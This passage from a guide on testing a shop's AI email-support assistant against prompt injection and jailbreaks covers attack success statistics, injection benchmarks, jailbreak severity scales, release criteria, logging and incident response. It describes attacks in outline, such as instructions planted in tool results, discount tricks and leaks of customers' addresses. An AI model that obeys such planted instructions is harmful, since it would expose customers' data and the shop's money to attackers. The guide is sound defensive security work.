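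Rehberger then tried an attack aimed at that product, and it succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time on a small sample. Even the wider limit was far too low for this attack, because a confidence limit covers only the kinds of attack the testers sampled. The shop should therefore also have someone who didn't build the feature spend a few days looking for an attack that works.

If the judge misses a quarter of real leaks, the limit for 300 clean trials rises from 1 to about 1.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues got very different success rates from the same attacks when they changed the judge and the number of tries. A result therefore means little without the number of turns, the number of retries, the judge and the model version. The shop might record: "No draft above 10 per cent in 300 conversations of up to eight emails, with two rewrites per refusal, judged by code, against an attacker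 that adapted to each reply." *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports the attacker's budget in dollars, which makes it easier to compare with the value of the stolen data.

### Public benchmarks

Benchmarks help a developer choose a model before there is a feature to test. Five of the benchmarks in use in 2026 cover different parts of the prompt-injection problem.

Research on defences usually starts with AgentDojo, while AgentDyn and MemoryDojo are more specialised. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. In early December it was adding results for version 2.0 of its indirect prompt injection benchmark. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It adapts its attacks from ones the company has found in real products.

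| Benchmark | What it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with instructions planted in tool results | The user's request usually specifies most of the task, and the best defences stop nearly all the standard attacks |
| AgentDyn | 60 tasks in which agents often have to change their plans | Few tasks, and standard attacks that don't adapt to the defence |
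| MemoryDojo | An instruction planted in the first of 3 to 35 tasks | Results depend heavily on the memory system |
| Gray Swan's injection benchmark | Attacks that people developed in contests | Results describe models, not a particular product |
| FrontierBreach | Data theft, ransomware and tampering during long business tasks | The company that publishes it sells security services |

A benchmark is saturated when so few attacks succeed that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. PromptArmor describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that's right, the model would get a perfect score on every other known benchmark, and those scores would reflect the benchmarks' limits more than the model's safety. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the claim, but Claude Fable 5.1 showed a similar pattern, scoring almost perfectly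 on a fixed Gray Swan set but poorly against a stronger attacker.

Contests go out of date more slowly because people keep inventing attacks. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the relaunched contest focuses on agents and offers $300,000 in prizes. In Gray Swan's November contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.1 Terra and would almost certainly succeed against Nemotron.

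MLCommons, an industry consortium, measures a system's safety with ordinary harmful requests, then measures it again with widely known jailbreaks applied and reports the difference as a "resilience gap". Developers can make the same comparison in their own tests. The gap covers only attacks that are already public, so a small gap is the least developers should expect from a model.

A good benchmark score is a reason to shortlist a model, but the shop still has to test its own feature.

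### Grading what the tests find

Testing usually turns up more problems than a team can fix at once, so the team needs a way to rank them. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades a jailbreak by what it enables an attacker to do, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy.

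A draft scale from Anthropic uses similar criteria and shows how such a grade can work in practice. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on it in early July. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it scores each on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
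- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Reviewers can raise the final level but can't lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open problem.

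Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before anyone knew about it would have scored high. A jailbreak with the same result would get level 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Such a scale suits model providers better than it suits the shop. Anthropic's scale would put both a customer who gets a 40 per cent discount and someone who gets the assistant to reveal a stranger's address at level 0, because neither has gained any ability to attack computers. It also excludes tricks that reveal a system prompt, though these could matter a good deal to a shop that had put something sensitive in its prompt.

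The shop can keep the structure and replace capability gain with harm to its customers and its business. A discount trick would score low for harm but high on the other axes if it works for any order and someone has posted it on a forum. A leaked address would score high for harm even if the attack needs the victim's order number. The rule against lowering a grade is worth copying, since a team with a release date has an obvious reason to argue for a lower one. The idea that grades change over time is also worth copying. An injection that can only produce an odd sentence becomes much more serious when the assistant gets a tool that reads payment records, so the shop should regrade its open problems whenever it adds a tool.

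### Official guidance

OWASP, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre publish advice that applies to a feature like this, but they wrote it for different purposes.

OWASP's list is the closest to a developer's checklist. Its 2025 edition recommended restricting the model's permissions, checking the format of its output, marking outside content, requiring human approval for risky actions and testing with simulated attacks. The list is quick to apply, but a team can tick every item even if it implements each measure weakly.

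NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework covers how an organisation runs its work, including who is responsible for a risk, how they measure it and what they do about it. A 2024 companion for generative AI lists direct and indirect prompt injection as security risks. NIST was still developing its advice on agents in early 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a reply, dated 9 March, to a request by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for views on agent security.

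David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre is the most sceptical about filters. It warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. It also warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. It mainly recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, along with training for developers. The post follows the headings of ETSI TS 104 223, a European AI security standard.

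The shop could combine the three sources of advice, using the National Cyber Security Centre's to decide whether and how to build the feature, OWASP's to look for gaps, and NIST's to decide who signs off. None of them sets a maximum attack success rate for a safe release, so the shop has to choose its own.

### Deciding whether to release

The shop should write its release criteria before testing starts, or it will be tempted to fit them to the results. They might be:

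- All tests with the model replaced by an attacker pass.
- No planted secret reaches anyone who isn't entitled to it, in any test.
- In 300 adaptive conversations, no draft exceeds the discount limit.
- Employees can send at least 85 per cent of the drafts for ordinary emails with little editing.
- A named manager has read the list of remaining risks and accepted them in writing.

If a secret leaks during a test, developers should not release the feature until they have closed the route it took. Adding a sentence to the system prompt may make that test pass without changing what an attacker can do, as with Rahman and Kim's brittle confidentiality rule.

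The discount criterion could reasonably be looser. If 1 per cent of 1,000 attempts a year succeeded, and each success cost the shop $15, it would lose $150 a year. At the same rate, ten addresses would leak, and one of those could lead a violent former partner to someone's door. The manager has to sign because, as David C points out, the people who own the risk have to know that no product will remove it completely. If they can't accept the risk, the shop can give the assistant less data or not release it.

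A shop whose feature meets its criteria can still start small, running it on perhaps 5 per cent of incoming email for two weeks, because real customers will write things that no tester thought of.

### Retesting after a change

The test results apply only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and surrounding code that was tested. The tests without a live model are cheap enough to run after every change. When the shop changes the model or edits the system prompt, it should also rerun the attack conversations and the ordinary emails. When it adds a tool, data source or approved web address, it should review the threat model, because the addition may create a combination that nobody has marked. The shop should also ask its provider for a fixed model version, so that the model doesn't change without warning.

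It helps to change one thing at a time. If the shop changes its model and its prompt on the same day and the results get worse, it won't know which change to undo. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method based on isolating single variables, drawn from a study of 14 models.

Small differences are hard to interpret. If an old version let through none of 300 attacks and a new one lets through three, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in eight even if the versions were equally safe. That is too little evidence to conclude that the new version is worse in general, but the developers still need to find out how those three attacks worked.

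If developers keep repairing a feature until it passes the same tests, it will pass those tests but may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The company should hold some attacks back for the final check and replace them once the developers have seen them. It should also retest the feature every few months with newly published attacks, even if nothing has changed.

### Preparing for an incident

The shop should set up logging before anything goes wrong. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, which may mean the model's full input and output along with every tool call. Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. Twenty failed lookups of other customers' orders could be the first sign of an attack, before any data leaks. The logs will contain customers' personal data, so the shop should give few people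 access to them and delete them after a set period.

The feature also needs an off switch that doesn't depend on the model. For the support assistant, this can be a setting that sends all email straight to staff. Separate switches for the memory, the article search and links in drafts would let the shop turn off one of them without losing the whole feature. Turning off the assistant doesn't remove drafts it has already saved, so the switch should also keep unsent drafts from going out. The team should practise using the switch, preferably without help from the person who wrote it.

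People who find a flaw need somewhere to report it. A page on the shop's website can give an address and promise a reply within a few days. A person, not the support assistant, should read those emails, because a report may quote the attack in full. After Atlassian stopped answering PromptArmor about a flaw in Rovo, the researchers eventually published it.

If the fault lies in the model, the shop has to report it to the provider, which may be difficult. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, finds in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run reward programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic also accepts reports about cyberattacks, but a broken discount rule fits none of these categories. Gleave also describes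 companies that dispute a flaw's severity and set their own timetable for fixing it, so the shop should be able to contain a problem without the provider's help.

After a real leak, someone has to work out whose data got out and, if the risk to those people is high, notify them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally has 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify the regulator. The shop can rehearse this by planting a fictional customer's address in a test copy of the assistant. One tester leaks the address, and a colleague who doesn't know how tries to trace the leak from the logs alone. If that takes a week, the shop needs better logs before it releases the feature.
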